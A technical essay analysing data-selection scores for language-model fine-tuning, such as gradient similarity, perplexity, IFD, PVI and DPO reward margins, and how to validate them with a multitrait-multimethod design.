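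Changing the scale of one coordinate can make the same two items look unrelated, similar or nearly opposite under cosine similarity. For example, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. Tripling the first coordinate in both vectors gives (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a cosine of 0.8. Tripling the second coordinate instead gives (1, 3) and (1, −3), with a cosine of −0.8.

Regularisation, a penalty on large values that helps prevent a model from fitting noise, determines whether training fixes the scale. One common penalty applies to the product of the user and item matrices, and every such rescaling is equally good under it. Steck and colleagues show that in a special case, one permitted rescaling makes the cosine between any two different items exactly 0. Another common penalty applies to the two matrices separately and does fix the scale, but Steck and colleagues leave open whether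 that scale is the best one for measuring meaning. In a simulation with 1,000 items in five known groups, the choice of scale greatly changed the pattern of similarities.

Their proofs cover only linear models. They expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems, because several kinds of regularisation interact there, but they didn't test any. In reply, Bouhsine (2026, *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*) argued that the problem is applying cosine to vectors that weren't trained for it. If training forces every vector to have length 1, rescaling would break that constraint. Setting the lengths to 1 after training is too late, because the arbitrary scale has already changed the directions.

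The proof in this reply has a gap. Shrunk to length 1, the two item vectors above become (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). They can be rescaled to (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5), which also have length 1 but a cosine of 0.5 instead of 0. But with many items pointing in varied directions, no rescaling would keep all the lengths at 1, so the argument should hold for most real data.

Steck and colleagues also suggested training for cosine directly, so the two sides largely agree on the remedy. For data selection, the objection is weaker against embedding models trained with cosine than against hidden states from an ordinary language model, which was trained to predict the next token. A developer can usually find out which kind a pipeline uses. Fixing the scale makes cosine values well defined, but they could still reflect topic instead of redundancy.

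### Gradients

Gradient measures compare what two examples would do to a model. Training changes the model's parameters θ, the numbers that determine its output, in order to reduce a loss ℓ. For an instruction-response example, the loss is low when the model assigns a high probability to the response. The gradient ∇ℓ gives the rate at which the loss would rise as each parameter increased, so training moves the parameters a small distance the other way. One step on example z with learning rate η gives

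θ′ = θ − η∇ℓ(z).

For a small step, a first-order Taylor expansion treats the loss on another example z′ as a straight line:

ℓ(z′; θ′) ≈ ℓ(z′; θ) + ∇ℓ(z′)·(θ′ − θ).

Replacing θ′ − θ with −η∇ℓ(z) gives

ℓ(z′; θ′) − ℓ(z′; θ) ≈ −η ∇ℓ(z′)·∇ℓ(z).

If the inner product of the two gradients is positive, training on z should reduce the loss on z′. Suppose a model had only two parameters, and the gradients were (2, 1) for the original berry question with its answer, (2, 0.5) for the paraphrase and (1, −3) for the negated copy. With a learning rate of 0.01, a step on the paraphrase would reduce the original's loss by about 0.045, and a step on the negated copy would increase it by about 0.01. In a real model, the negated copy might instead reduce the original's loss, for example by teaching the model to answer such questions with a short list. The measure is meant to reflect the net effect, whatever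 its cause. The score also depends on the answer, so giving the paraphrase a wrong answer would change it.

LESS (Xia et al.) uses this result to choose instruction data for a target task, given a few examples of that task.

1. Train a model on a random 5 per cent of the pool and save a copy after each of four passes. This training adds a small set of parameters and changes only those, which keeps the gradients below 2 per cent of their full size.
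2. For each example in the pool, calculate the update that training on it would cause, and compress it to 8,192 numbers with a random projection that roughly preserves inner products.
3. Average the gradients of the target examples in each subtask and compare each average with every pool example's update. Add up the results over the four saved copies, and give each pool example its highest score on any subtask.
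4. Train the final model on the top 5 per cent of the pool.

The score of a pool example z for a target example z′ is

Σᵢ ηᵢ cos(∇ℓ(z′; θᵢ), Γ(z; θᵢ)),

where i runs over the saved copies and ηᵢ is the average learning rate in each pass. Γ is the update made by Adam, the usual training algorithm, which rescales each parameter's gradient using averages of earlier gradients.

The derivation gives an inner product, but LESS uses cosine similarity because the inner product favours short responses. A response's loss is averaged over its tokens, and longer responses tend to have smaller gradients, which lowers their inner products. Randomly chosen examples averaged 105 tokens. For three target benchmarks, the examples selected by inner product averaged 11, 20 and 19 tokens, and those selected by cosine averaged 15, 44 and 101. The cosine selections were still very short for the first benchmark,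 a multiple-choice test, which may be appropriate because its answers are single letters.

Switching to cosine discards the gradient's length, which indicates how much an example would change the model. An example that the model has almost fully learned has a very small gradient, but it can still score highly if that gradient points the right way.

LESS also scores each pool example independently of the others. As Xia and colleagues acknowledge, two exact duplicates would get the same high score, as though the second helped as much as the first. If the original berry question matched the target, LESS would probably select the paraphrase as well. LESS measures relevance to a target, so a developer who also wants to avoid redundancy must compare the pool examples with one another.

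The scores also depend on the state of the model. When Xia and colleagues took gradients from the untrained base model, the selected data gave an average benchmark score of 46.2, compared with 46.0 for random data and 49.3 for standard LESS. Part of the gap from standard LESS may come from the optimiser, because the base-model version had to use plain gradients instead of Adam's updates. Xia and colleagues also read the lowest-scoring examples, some with negative scores, and found no pattern that explained the scores, so reading a few examples is a weak check on what a gradient score measures.

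Gradients take a lot of computation. LESS took 48 hours on one A100 graphics processor to calculate them for about 270,000 examples, and less than a minute to make the final selection. *LESSER* (Zhang, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation by using only the gradients of the model's output layer.

### Predictions

Predictive similarity compares the probabilities that one model assigns to possible answers. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, designed it to group benchmark questions, but it could also compare instruction-response examples. At each position in the correct answer, the model sees the correct text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Averaging these probabilities over all positions gives one distribution p̄ per question. The similarity of questions i and j is

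S(i, j) = exp(−(τ/2)·[KL(p̄ᵢ‖p̄ⱼ) + KL(p̄ⱼ‖p̄ᵢ)]).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ p ln(p/q), is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they become more different. The number τ sets the scale.

To simplify the berry example, suppose the model chooses between two one-token answers, "blackberries" and "holly". It gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 for the original and the paraphrase, and 0.2 and 0.8 for the negated copy. With τ = 1, the original has a similarity of 1 to the paraphrase and 0.44 to the negated copy, so the measure ranks them correctly. But it ignores whether the predictions are correct. If the model missed the word "not" and made the same predictions for all three prompts, every similarity would be 1. A filter using this score could then delete the negated copy, even though the model needs to train on it.

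Averaging over positions also discards the order of the answer's tokens. Unrelated questions with the same answer format, such as "yes" or "no", might score as similar. In long answers, the average may mostly reflect common words.

Other measures compare how well several models perform on two items. Uzunoğlu and colleagues describe one that takes the log probability each model gives to the correct answer and correlates these values between two questions. Another uses only whether each model was right or wrong. A question about edible berries and its paraphrase should get similar results, because both require the same knowledge. But a berry question and an algebra problem could also correlate strongly if large models solved both and small models solved neither, in which case the similarity score would partly measure difficulty.

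## What informativeness measures compute

Most informativeness measures, like predictive similarity, start from the probabilities that a model assigns to the tokens of a known response. Some use these probabilities directly. Others track how they change during training or compare them with the probabilities of the same response without its prompt.

### Loss and perplexity

For a response y of N tokens to a prompt x, the per-token loss is

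L(y|x) = −(1/N) Σⱼ ln p(yⱼ | x, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁),

where p is the probability the model gives to token j after seeing the prompt and the correct tokens before it. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss:

PPL(y|x) = exp(L(y|x)).

If a response has three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, its loss is 1.39 and its perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens at each position. Loss and perplexity always rank examples in the same order, and any language model can calculate them in one pass without further training.

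Both fit the definition of difficulty used here, but neither shows why a response is hard. An answer containing an unusual surname has a high loss even if the prompt is clear, and so does a wrong answer. Averaging can also hide the token that matters. Suppose a 100-token answer has 99 tokens with a loss of 0.1 each and one decisive token that the model gives a probability of 0.001. The average loss is only 0.17, so the answer looks easy even though the model would almost certainly get the decisive token wrong.

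### Following an example through training

Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, scored examples by recording a classifier's probability for the correct label after each epoch (a full pass through the training data). Confidence is the mean of these probabilities and variability is their standard deviation. Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, extended both scores to responses of many tokens by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities. If qₑ is that mean after epoch e, and there are E epochs,

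confidence μ = (1/E) Σₑ qₑ

variability σ = √[(1/E) Σₑ (qₑ − μ)²].

Since qₑ is 1 divided by the perplexity after epoch e, confidence is the average inverse perplexity across epochs. An example with qₑ values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 has a confidence of 0.5 and a variability of 0.24. One that stays at 0.1 has a confidence of 0.1 and a variability of 0.

Swayamdipta and colleagues found that many examples with low confidence and low variability had the wrong label. In one, Jason is in financial trouble and Joel is not, because one of them managed a fortune poorly, and the label wrongly identifies that person as Joel. Selecting for low confidence therefore favours labelling errors as well as hard problems. High variability was meant to find examples on which the model's predictions fluctuate, but the formula ignores the order of the epochs. If the probability of the labelled answer goes from 0.2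 to 0.5 to 0.8, that suggests steady learning, while 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2 suggest learning followed by forgetting, yet both sequences have a variability of 0.24.

Confidence and variability also constrain each other. For numbers between 0 and 1 with mean μ, the standard deviation can't exceed √(μ(1 − μ)). Variability can therefore reach 0.5 when confidence is 0.5, but only 0.3 when confidence is 0.9. This limit helps explain why plots of the two scores form a bell shape, and it means some of the relationship between them follows from arithmetic.

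Variance of gradients (VoG), another measure first used with classifiers, tracks the model's sensitivity to the prompt. A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities. VoG takes the gradient of each correct response token's logit with respect to the embeddings of the prompt tokens, and averages over the response. (LESS, by contrast, uses gradients with respect to the model's parameters.) If Gₑ is the result after epoch e and Ḡ is its mean over epochs, the spread of each component is

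V = (1/√E) Σₑ (Gₑ − Ḡ)².

The version printed by Pandia and colleagues omits the sum over epochs, which the calculation needs. VoG averages V over all components, subtracts the dataset's average and divides by its standard deviation. A component with values of 1, 3 and 5 over three epochs has a spread of 4.6, and one that stays at 3 has a spread of 0. The measure is based on the idea that gradients settle early for easy examples and keep changing for difficult ones.

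### What the prompt adds

A response can be hard to predict even when its prompt helps a great deal. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021) set out to measure that help in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*. They imagine encrypting texts whose sentiment a model must classify. The encrypted texts contain as much information about sentiment as before, in the usual mathematical sense, but a model that can't decrypt them can't use it. Usable information therefore depends on a family of models, which they call V.

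Pointwise V-usable information (PVI) applies this idea to a single example:

PVI(x → y) = −log₂ g[∅](y) + log₂ g′[x](y).

Here g is a copy of the model fine-tuned with every input replaced by an empty string, and g′ is a copy fine-tuned with the real inputs. If g gives the correct label a probability of 1/8 and g′ gives it 1/2, PVI is 3 − 1 = 2 bits. A higher PVI means the example is easier for the model. If the probabilities were swapped, PVI would be −2 bits. Negative values can occur when the label is wrong.

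PVI depends on the dataset as well as the model. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that "That was great!" with a positive label should have a different PVI in a dataset of restaurant reviews than in one of film reviews. They calculate PVI on examples held out from fine-tuning, but data selection usually requires scores for the training pool itself. Pandia and colleagues score the same examples they fine-tune on. If the model has memorised a wrong answer, that example would then look easy. Fine-tuning on half the pool and scoring the other half would reduce this problem. Pandia and colleagues also swap the names of the two models in their description of PVI, so implementations should use the original definition.

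*Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) avoids fine-tuning. It prompts one model twice, once with a few worked examples and once with the same answers but empty inputs, and takes the difference between the log probabilities of the correct label. It numbers the labels so that each target is a single token, so it doesn't need to account for response length.

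### Two formulas for instruction-following difficulty

Instruction-following difficulty (IFD) also compares a response with and without its prompt. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, introduced it because a high loss may come from the answer itself and not from the instruction. They divide the loss with the prompt by the loss without it:

loss ratio = L(y|x) / L(y).

Six months later, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Superfiltering*, used perplexities instead, under the same name and with the same lead author:

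perplexity ratio = PPL(y|x) / PPL(y) = exp(L(y|x) − L(y)).

*Superfiltering* describes IFD as a comparison of "losses or perplexities", but the two formulas can rank examples in opposite orders, as these invented examples show.

| | Loss without prompt | Loss with prompt | Loss ratio | Perplexity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example A | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| Example B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.61 |

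Both papers keep the examples with the highest scores below 1. With room for one example, the loss ratio would keep A and the perplexity ratio would keep B. The loss ratio reflects the proportion of the loss that the prompt removes, a quarter for A and half for B. The perplexity ratio reflects the amount, which is 1 for A and 0.5 for B. In general,

perplexity ratio = exp(−L(y) × (1 − loss ratio)).

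If every response in a pool had the same loss without its prompt, the two formulas would give the same ranking. The more these losses vary, the more the two rankings can differ.

*Quality over Quantity* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a paper on selecting data for chip design code, shows that the loss ratio is below 1 exactly when the prompt lowers the loss. The same is true of the perplexity ratio. If the same model does the scoring, both ratios are therefore above 1 for the same examples, which are rejected as mismatched, and the ratios differ only in how they rank the rest.

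Using a ratio of perplexities instead of losses is a particular problem for predictable responses. A loss can't fall below 0, so the perplexity ratio can't fall below exp(−L(y)), where L(y) is the response's loss without the prompt. If a stock refusal has a loss of 0.05 without its prompt, the perplexity ratio would be 0.95 even if the prompt removed all of that loss. This is near the top of the range that pipelines keep. If the prompt removed half of the loss, the loss ratio would be 0.5 and the perplexity ratio 0.98. A filter based on perplexities could thus select the refusal as one of the hardest examples in the pool because its loss is already low without the prompt.

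Both versions remain in use. Shen and colleagues use the loss ratio, while Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, use the perplexity ratio. *Momentum for Reasoning* (2026) adds a third formula, "conditional IFD", for models that write out their reasoning before answering. It is the loss of the answer without the reasoning minus its loss with the reasoning. A high conditional IFD means that the context helped a lot, whereas a high value of either ratio means that it helped little. A developer comparing IFD results from different papers needs to know which formula each one uses.

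### What does a high score mean?

Researchers also interpret the same formula differently. *From Quantity to Quality* takes a high IFD to mean that the prompt gave the model little help, and infers that the instruction is hard to follow. *CodeACT* (2024), a method for training models on code, takes a high score as a sign that the example is complex. It attributes low scores to simple tasks or to instructions that contain detailed information.

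Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) interpret the perplexity ratio the opposite way in *Towards Automatic Continual Learning*, which describes a system that repeatedly updates a medical model. They take a high score to mean that the response depends strongly on its prompt. But the ratio is 1 when the prompt makes no difference, and it falls as the prompt becomes more helpful. Their filter keeps scores between a chosen minimum and 1, so it removes the responses that depend most on their prompts, although its stated purpose is to remove those that depend least.

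Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Instruction and Reasoning Data shape Post-Training*, describe IFD as the ratio of perplexity without the instruction to perplexity with it. Taken literally, this inverts the usual fraction and would give example A a score of 2.72. But they say a high score indicates an ambiguous or unhelpful instruction, which fits the usual fraction. They use the 200 examples with the highest scores as their high-quality set. Ambiguous instructions would make poor training data, so this selection works only if most high scores come from something else, such as hard tasks with clear instructions.

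The ratio can't distinguish those cases. *QAQ* (Lei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) points out that, in machine-written code data, a model may assign low probability to an answer because the task is hard or because the answer is a hallucination. One pair in the paper's data combines the greeting "Hi!" with an incoherent response.

How IFD is interpreted can change the conclusion of an experiment. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) rewrote the instructions in preference data, then used IFD to check whether the rewriting had simply made the tasks easier. Scores rose for 54.38 per cent of the examples. If IFD measures difficulty, this is evidence against that explanation. If a high score means that the instruction is unhelpful, the result suggests that many of the rewritten instructions helped the model less than the originals did.

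Under the definitions used here, IFD is closer to an inverse measure of prompt-response fit than to a measure of difficulty. Example A has a loss of 3 with its prompt and B has a loss of 0.5, so A is much harder to predict, but B has the higher perplexity ratio and is therefore ranked as more difficult. As a measure of fit, IFD reflects only how much the response depends on the prompt, not whether the response is correct. For example, "Quito" is the wrong answer to a question about the capital of Peru, but the question probably makes it more likely than it would be on its own, which would give a ratio below 1.

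### Which model has to be trained first

A score also depends on which model calculates it, and some scores require training runs before the developer has selected any data.

| Score | Scoring model | Training before scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, perplexity | Any language model | None |
| Confidence, variability, VoG | A model saved after each epoch | One full run on the pool |
| PVI | Two fine-tuned copies, one with empty prompts | Two full runs |
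| In-context PVI | One model with two sets of worked examples | None |
| IFD, original version | A model trained on about 1,000 examples from the pool | One short run |
| IFD, *Superfiltering* version | GPT-2, with 124 million parameters | None |

The original IFD procedure groups the pool's instructions into 100 clusters, takes ten examples from each and trains the scoring model on them for one epoch. *Superfiltering* skips this step because it found that small and large models rank examples in similar orders. Switching from one procedure to the other changes both the formula and the scoring model, so either could cause a difference in the results.

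Pandia and colleagues estimated the computation with a common rule of thumb: scoring takes 2 operations per parameter per token, and a training pass takes 6. Three epochs of training take 18, so confidence, variability and VoG each require nine times as much computation as perplexity. PVI requires two such runs, or 18 times as much as perplexity. On Social IQa, a set of questions about social situations, this came to 25 quadrillion operations for perplexity, 225 quadrillion each for confidence, variability and VoG, and 450 quadrillion for PVI. A score that requires two such runs doesn't help a developer who wants to avoid training on the full pool, unless they can reuse the score.

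### When agreement is only algebra

Two scores with different names may contain the same losses. The logarithm of the perplexity ratio is

ln(perplexity ratio) = L(y|x) − L(y).

A PVI-style difference, calculated per token with one model and natural logarithms, is

L(y) − L(y|x).

The two scores are negatives of each other. Example A scores −1 on the first and 1 on the second, and B scores −0.5 and 0.5. A rank correlation of −1 between the scores across a pool would confirm that the code worked, but it would not be evidence that either score measures difficulty.

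The identity does not hold if the losses come from different models, as in the original PVI, so agreement between that version and IFD is partly an empirical finding. It also does not hold if one score uses totals and the other uses averages. Pandia and colleagues calculate PVI from the probability of the whole response, which multiplies the average difference per token by the number of tokens. If A has 10 tokens and B has 100, their total differences are 10 and 50 nats, or about 14 and 72 bits. PVI then makes B look easier only because B is longer, while the perplexity ratio makes A look easier.

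Scores can also share just one component. Suppose a developer measures difficulty by L(y|x) and poor fit by L(y|x) − L(y). If the two losses had equal variance and a correlation of r across the pool, the two scores would have a correlation of

√((1 − r) / 2).

The correlation between the two scores is 0.71 if the losses with and without the prompt are unrelated, and 0.32 if those losses have a correlation of r = 0.8. The second case is more plausible because an unusual answer tends to be unusual with or without its prompt. The scores would correlate this much even if nothing about the examples linked difficulty to poor fit. Perplexity and confidence overlap more directly, since confidence at a single epoch is 1 divided by perplexity. VoG doesn't contain the loss, so its agreement with confidence would be more informative, although both could reflect the quirks of one training run.

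Scores that look like mirror images may share less than expected. Lei and colleagues reverse the direction of IFD and measure how much the answer helps a model predict the question:

reverse score = ln PPL(x) − ln PPL(x|y).

In standard information theory, a question contains as much information about its answer as the answer does about the question. Lei and colleagues therefore treat the logarithm of IFD and their reverse score as two estimates of mutual information, but the rank correlation between them was only 0.252. They attribute this to differences in length and information density, and to models predicting better in one direction than the other. Dividing by length is enough to make the two differ. If a 10-token question and a 200-token answer share 20 units of information, the reverse score is 2 per token and the forward difference is 0.1 per token.

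The correlation of 0.252 is also surprising because it is positive. The logarithm of IFD falls as the prompt becomes more helpful, so two good estimates should correlate negatively. If Lei and colleagues used the ratio as they define it, the two scores give slightly conflicting estimates of which pairs fit together.

### Margins for preference pairs

A preference pair has two responses, so its scores usually measure the gap between them. The explicit reward margin uses a reward model, which developers train to give higher scores to better responses. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, define it as

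M_r = |r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)|,

where y_w is the preferred response, y_l is the rejected one and r is the reward model's score.

The implicit reward margin comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO treats the change in a response's probability as a reward:

r̂(x, y) = β ln[π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)].

Here π_θ is the probability under the current model, π_ref is the probability under a fixed reference model, usually a copy from before preference training, and β sets the scale. The implicit margin is

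M_π = |r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l)|.

Before training starts, the model and its reference are identical, so every implicit margin is 0 and the margins can't be used to rank pairs. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) therefore score pairs with a model that has already been through preference training and a copy from before that training, then train a different model on the selected pairs.

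Some earlier methods favoured pairs with large explicit margins and others favoured pairs with small implicit ones, which gives conflicting advice about a pair where both are large. Huang and colleagues combine the two in a metric called alignment potential:

M_AP = M_r − M_π.

At the optimum of DPO's objective, the implicit reward equals the explicit reward plus a term that depends only on the prompt. This term cancels in the margin, which is the difference between the two responses' rewards, so the implicit and explicit margins should be equal once the model has fully learned the preference. Alignment potential is meant to measure how far the model's current implicit margin is from the explicit margin.

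Suppose β is 0.1, and training has raised the log probability of the preferred response from −60 to −50 and lowered that of the rejected response from −40 to −45. The implicit rewards are 1 and −0.5, so the implicit margin is 1.5. If the reward model scores the responses 4 and 1, the explicit margin is 3 and the alignment potential is 1.5.

The absolute values make a large difference when the two models disagree. In one pair from Huang and colleagues, the reward model preferred an incorrect answer by 6.2, while the language model preferred the correct one, so the signed implicit margin was −5.5. Without absolute values, the score would be 6.2 − (−5.5) = 11.7, nearly seven times the average for the dataset. With them, it is 6.2 − 5.5 = 0.7, below the average of about 1.3, so the metric gives the mislabelled pair a low priority. But the score would also be 0.7 if the reward model were right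 and the language model wrong, and training on that pair could correct a serious mistake. The absolute values therefore help only if the language model is usually right in such disagreements.

Qi and colleagues use the signed implicit margin and treat smaller values as harder, so they would rank a pair at −5.5 near the top. The same pair's unsigned margin would be 5.5, which suggests that the model has already learned the preference. They justify their choice with DPO's gradient, which includes the factor 1/(1 + exp(Δ)) for a signed margin Δ. This factor is 0.004 at a margin of 5.5, 0.5 at 0 and 0.996 at −5.5. They argue that the training signal is strongest near 0, but this is true only if no margins are negative. Their ranking favours negative margins, where the factor is largest and labelling errors are a particular risk.

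Alignment potential also depends on β, because β multiplies only the implicit margin. Suppose one pair has an explicit margin of 3 and an implicit margin of 2, and another has margins of 1.5 and 0.2. Subtracting the implicit margin from the explicit one gives alignment potentials of 1 and 1.3, so the second pair ranks higher. Halving β with the same models changes the potentials to 2 and 1.4, so the first pair ranks higher. As β approaches 0, the ranking approaches that of the explicit margin alone. As β grows very large, the pairs with the smallest implicit margins rank highest. Multiplying all the reward model's scores by a constant would have a similar effect, so the subtraction is meaningful only if both rewards are on the same scale.

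"Implicit reward" has more than one formula too. SimPO, a variant of DPO, drops the reference model and divides the response's log probability by its length:

r̂(x, y) = β ln π_θ(y|x) / |y|.

DPO's implicit reward adds up the changes in log probability from the reference model over all the tokens, so a long response can build up a large reward from many small changes. SimPO's reward is β times the average log probability per token, or −β times the per-token loss. A SimPO margin is therefore proportional to the difference between two responses' losses, so it overlaps with any loss-based difficulty score that the same model calculates for either response.

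## Designing a multitrait-multimethod study of selection scores

Algebra is enough to show that two scores overlap, as a SimPO margin and a loss do, but testing whether either score measures what its name suggests requires data on several traits and several methods at once. The main requirement of the multitrait-multimethod design is that the researcher measures every trait by the same set of methods (Fiske, 1997, *The Method in Multitrait-Multimethod (MT-MM)*).

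### A grid of nine scores

The grid below is one illustration of this for instruction-response examples. Each cell gives one number per example, and a higher number means more of the trait.

| Trait | Lexical | Embedding | Information-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Highest word overlap with another pool example | Highest cosine with another pool example | Largest fall in response loss when another pool example is put in context |
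| Difficulty | Average rarity of the words in the response | Distance of the response from the pool's centre | Response loss with the prompt |
| Prompt-response fit | Share of the prompt's content words that recur in the response | Cosine between prompt and response | Fall in response loss when the prompt is given |

The pool's centre is the average of its response embeddings. Content words are words that carry meaning, unlike "the" or "of".

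Two of the cells have ready-made formulas in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*. For rarity, a word that occurs f times in the dataset's responses gets a weight of

1 / (1 + ln(f + 1)),

and the score averages these weights over the response. A word that occurs once has a weight of 0.59, and one that occurs 10,000 times has a weight of 0.10. The study calls this score "semantic density", although it uses no information about meaning, and calls the prompt-response cosine "alignment".

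The published measure closest to the information-based redundancy cell is in-context influence. Han and Huang put one example in front of another's prompt and record how far the second example's perplexity ratio falls. They count the fall toward the first example's score because they want examples that help with others. For a redundancy score, the fall should count toward the second example, because the pool may already contain its content.

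### Weak cells and shared components

Response loss matches the definition of difficulty almost exactly, but the measures in the other two difficulty cells are weak proxies. "Photosynthesis" is a rare word, but a model can easily predict it after a question about how plants make food. The product 4,508,712 may be close to many other numerical answers in embedding space even if the multiplication is hard.

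Measures of fit have similar problems. Word overlap is misleading because "Lima" shares no words with "What is the capital of Peru?", while a response that only repeats the question shares all of them. The prompt-response cosine would probably be almost as high for "Quito" as for "Lima". The information-based measure of redundancy can reflect format, since seeing one single-letter answer helps a model predict another on any subject. Subtracting the improvement in prediction that a random example in the same format produces would reduce this effect.

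These weaknesses affect how to interpret a low correlation. If word rarity and loss don't correlate, word rarity is more likely to be the measure that failed. A developer should write down such expectations before calculating the matrix.

Some cells also correlate by construction. Let a be the response's loss with its prompt, b its loss without the prompt, and c its loss with the prompt and another example in context. Difficulty is then a, fit is b − a, and redundancy is a − c. Suppose all three losses have a variance of 1 and every two of them correlate at r. The covariance of redundancy and fit is r − 1, and each has a variance of 2(1 − r), so their correlation is

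(r − 1) / [2(1 − r)] = −0.5

for any r below 1. Difficulty and fit share a loss too, which gives them a correlation of −0.32 if r is 0.8, and difficulty and redundancy correlate at 0.32 for the same reason. None of these correlations would be evidence about the traits. Calculating each cell with a different model would remove the errors peculiar to one model, but much of the built-in correlation would remain, because different models' losses tend to rise and fall together.

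The other two methods also link difficulty and redundancy, though more loosely. A response far from the pool's centre usually has fewer close neighbours, and a response full of rare words has fewer words that other examples could share. Difficulty and redundancy would therefore tend to correlate negatively within both methods.

### Why empty cells are a problem

Suppose half of each score's variance comes from its trait, 30 per cent from its method and 20 per cent from error, and that the traits and methods are all uncorrelated. Two scores that share only a trait would correlate at 0.5, two that share only a method at 0.3, and two that share neither at 0.

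Suppose a developer measures redundancy only with embeddings, difficulty only with loss and fit only with shared words. All three correlations between the scores would be 0. With only one method per trait, this wouldn't establish discriminant validity, because the correlations would also be 0 if traits supplied 10 per cent of the variance and methods 70 per cent. Adding a second embedding score for redundancy wouldn't help, since the two redundancy scores could agree because of the trait, the method or both.

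A single empty cell does less damage. The full grid has 36 correlations, including nine between scores that share a trait and nine between scores that share a method. One empty cell removes eight of the 36, including two of the three that test agreement on the affected trait. With only two methods, it would leave that trait with no test of agreement.

Researchers who work with existing measures often have to accept gaps. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 56 benchmarks rank 53 models. The benchmarks' creators hadn't varied concepts and methods systematically, so the study first compared average correlations within and between concepts. It then looked for method effects in smaller groups where benchmarks for the same concept used different formats, such as multiple choice and free answers graded by a model. In some cases, benchmarks with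 a common format or task structure correlated more strongly than benchmarks for the same concept.

### Pairs, examples or datasets

Redundancy is initially defined for pairs of examples, difficulty for single examples, and diversity for whole datasets, but all nine scores need the same unit of analysis. The single example is usually the best choice because filtering and weighting act on examples, and pairwise similarities can be reduced to one score per example by taking each example's highest similarity to any other.

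If the unit were a pair of examples, 2,000 examples would produce 1,999,000 rows. Each example would appear in 1,999 of them, so the sample would contain far less information than the same number of independent rows. Difficulty would also need an artificial definition for pairs, such as the difference between the two examples' losses. Datasets are the right unit for comparing whole selections, but 50 candidate selections give only 50 rows.

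Results for one unit of analysis may not hold for another. If some sources consist of templated text, their average word overlap and cosine similarity could both be high. The two scores would then correlate strongly across sources, even if they were high for different pairs of examples within each source.

### Which examples to sample

Redundancy scores depend on the size of the pool. Suppose every example in a pool of 2 million has one near-copy. In a random sample of 2,000, each example's near-copy would have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of also being sampled. Comparing the sampled examples only with one another would therefore reveal almost no redundancy. The study should score a sample but compare each sampled example with the whole pool.

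Search indexes make this practical for words and embeddings, but no one could put 2 million examples in context for each of 2,000 responses. A shortlist of 20 lexical neighbours, 20 embedding neighbours and 20 random examples for each response would need 120,000 loss calculations. Han and Huang draw their shortlist from embedding neighbours alone. Doing the same in the grid would restrict the information-based score to repetition that embeddings had already found, and so inflate the agreement between the two methods.

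Simple random sampling can also draw too few examples from small sources. *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (Gu, Pang and Shen, 2026) used a pool of about 330,000 examples from six sources, of which 7,473 were school mathematics problems. A random sample of 2,000 would include about 45 of these, too few for a separate matrix. Sampling 400 examples from each source avoids the problem.

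The analyst should calculate a separate matrix for each source before averaging, because relationships between scores can differ between sources. *"High-Quality" Data* found that, among examples with the longest responses relative to their prompts, 48.7 per cent of those in the Natural Instructions dataset were in the top third for prompt-response cosine, compared with 20 per cent of those in FLAN. A single correlation for the combined data would hide this difference.

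### Sample size and related examples

With n independent examples, the standard error of a correlation r is about

(1 − r²) / √n.

For a correlation of 0.3 and 2,000 examples, this is 0.02, which gives a 95 per cent interval of about 0.26 to 0.34.

Alignment examples are often not independent, because developers generate many from the same seed prompt or template. If m examples come from each template and scores within a template correlate at ρ, the effective sample size shrinks by a factor of roughly 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 examples per template and a ρ of 0.3, the factor is 6.7, so the 2,000 examples count as about 300 independent ones and the interval widens to about 0.2 to 0.4.

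Resampling whole templates gives more accurate confidence intervals than resampling single examples. Similarly, Desai and colleagues resampled whole families of models because related models tend to get related scores. In preference data, the two responses to a prompt should also be resampled together. *Modern applications of cross-classified random effects models in social and behavioral research* applies random-effects models to multitrait-multimethod data. These models can account for such groups and include covariates such as length.

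### Rank or linear correlation

A linear (Pearson) correlation measures how closely two scores follow a straight line, and a rank (Spearman) correlation measures how similarly they rank examples. Loss and perplexity, for example, have a rank correlation of 1 but a lower linear correlation.

Rank correlation suits filtering and handles narrow-range cosines and long-tailed perplexities better than linear correlation does. Linear correlation is more relevant to weighting, which also uses the distances between scores. Neither specifically measures agreement near the cut-off, so a developer who keeps 5 per cent of a pool also needs to compare which examples each score selects. Scatter plots are also worth checking because a U-shaped relationship can produce a correlation near 0.

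### Length and language

Length can make scores for different traits correlate. If z is length, the correlation between scores x and y after removing its linear effect is

(r_xy − r_xz·r_yz) / √[(1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)].

If word overlap and cosine similarity correlate at 0.5, and each correlates with length at 0.6, controlling for length lowers their correlation to 0.22. But this may also remove real differences in difficulty. Reporting the matrix with and without the correction shows how much the conclusions depend on it.

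Developers should test several nuisance variables, because length isn't always the main one. In Li and colleagues' gratitude score, length and style features explained only about 2 per cent of the variance, far less than topic did.

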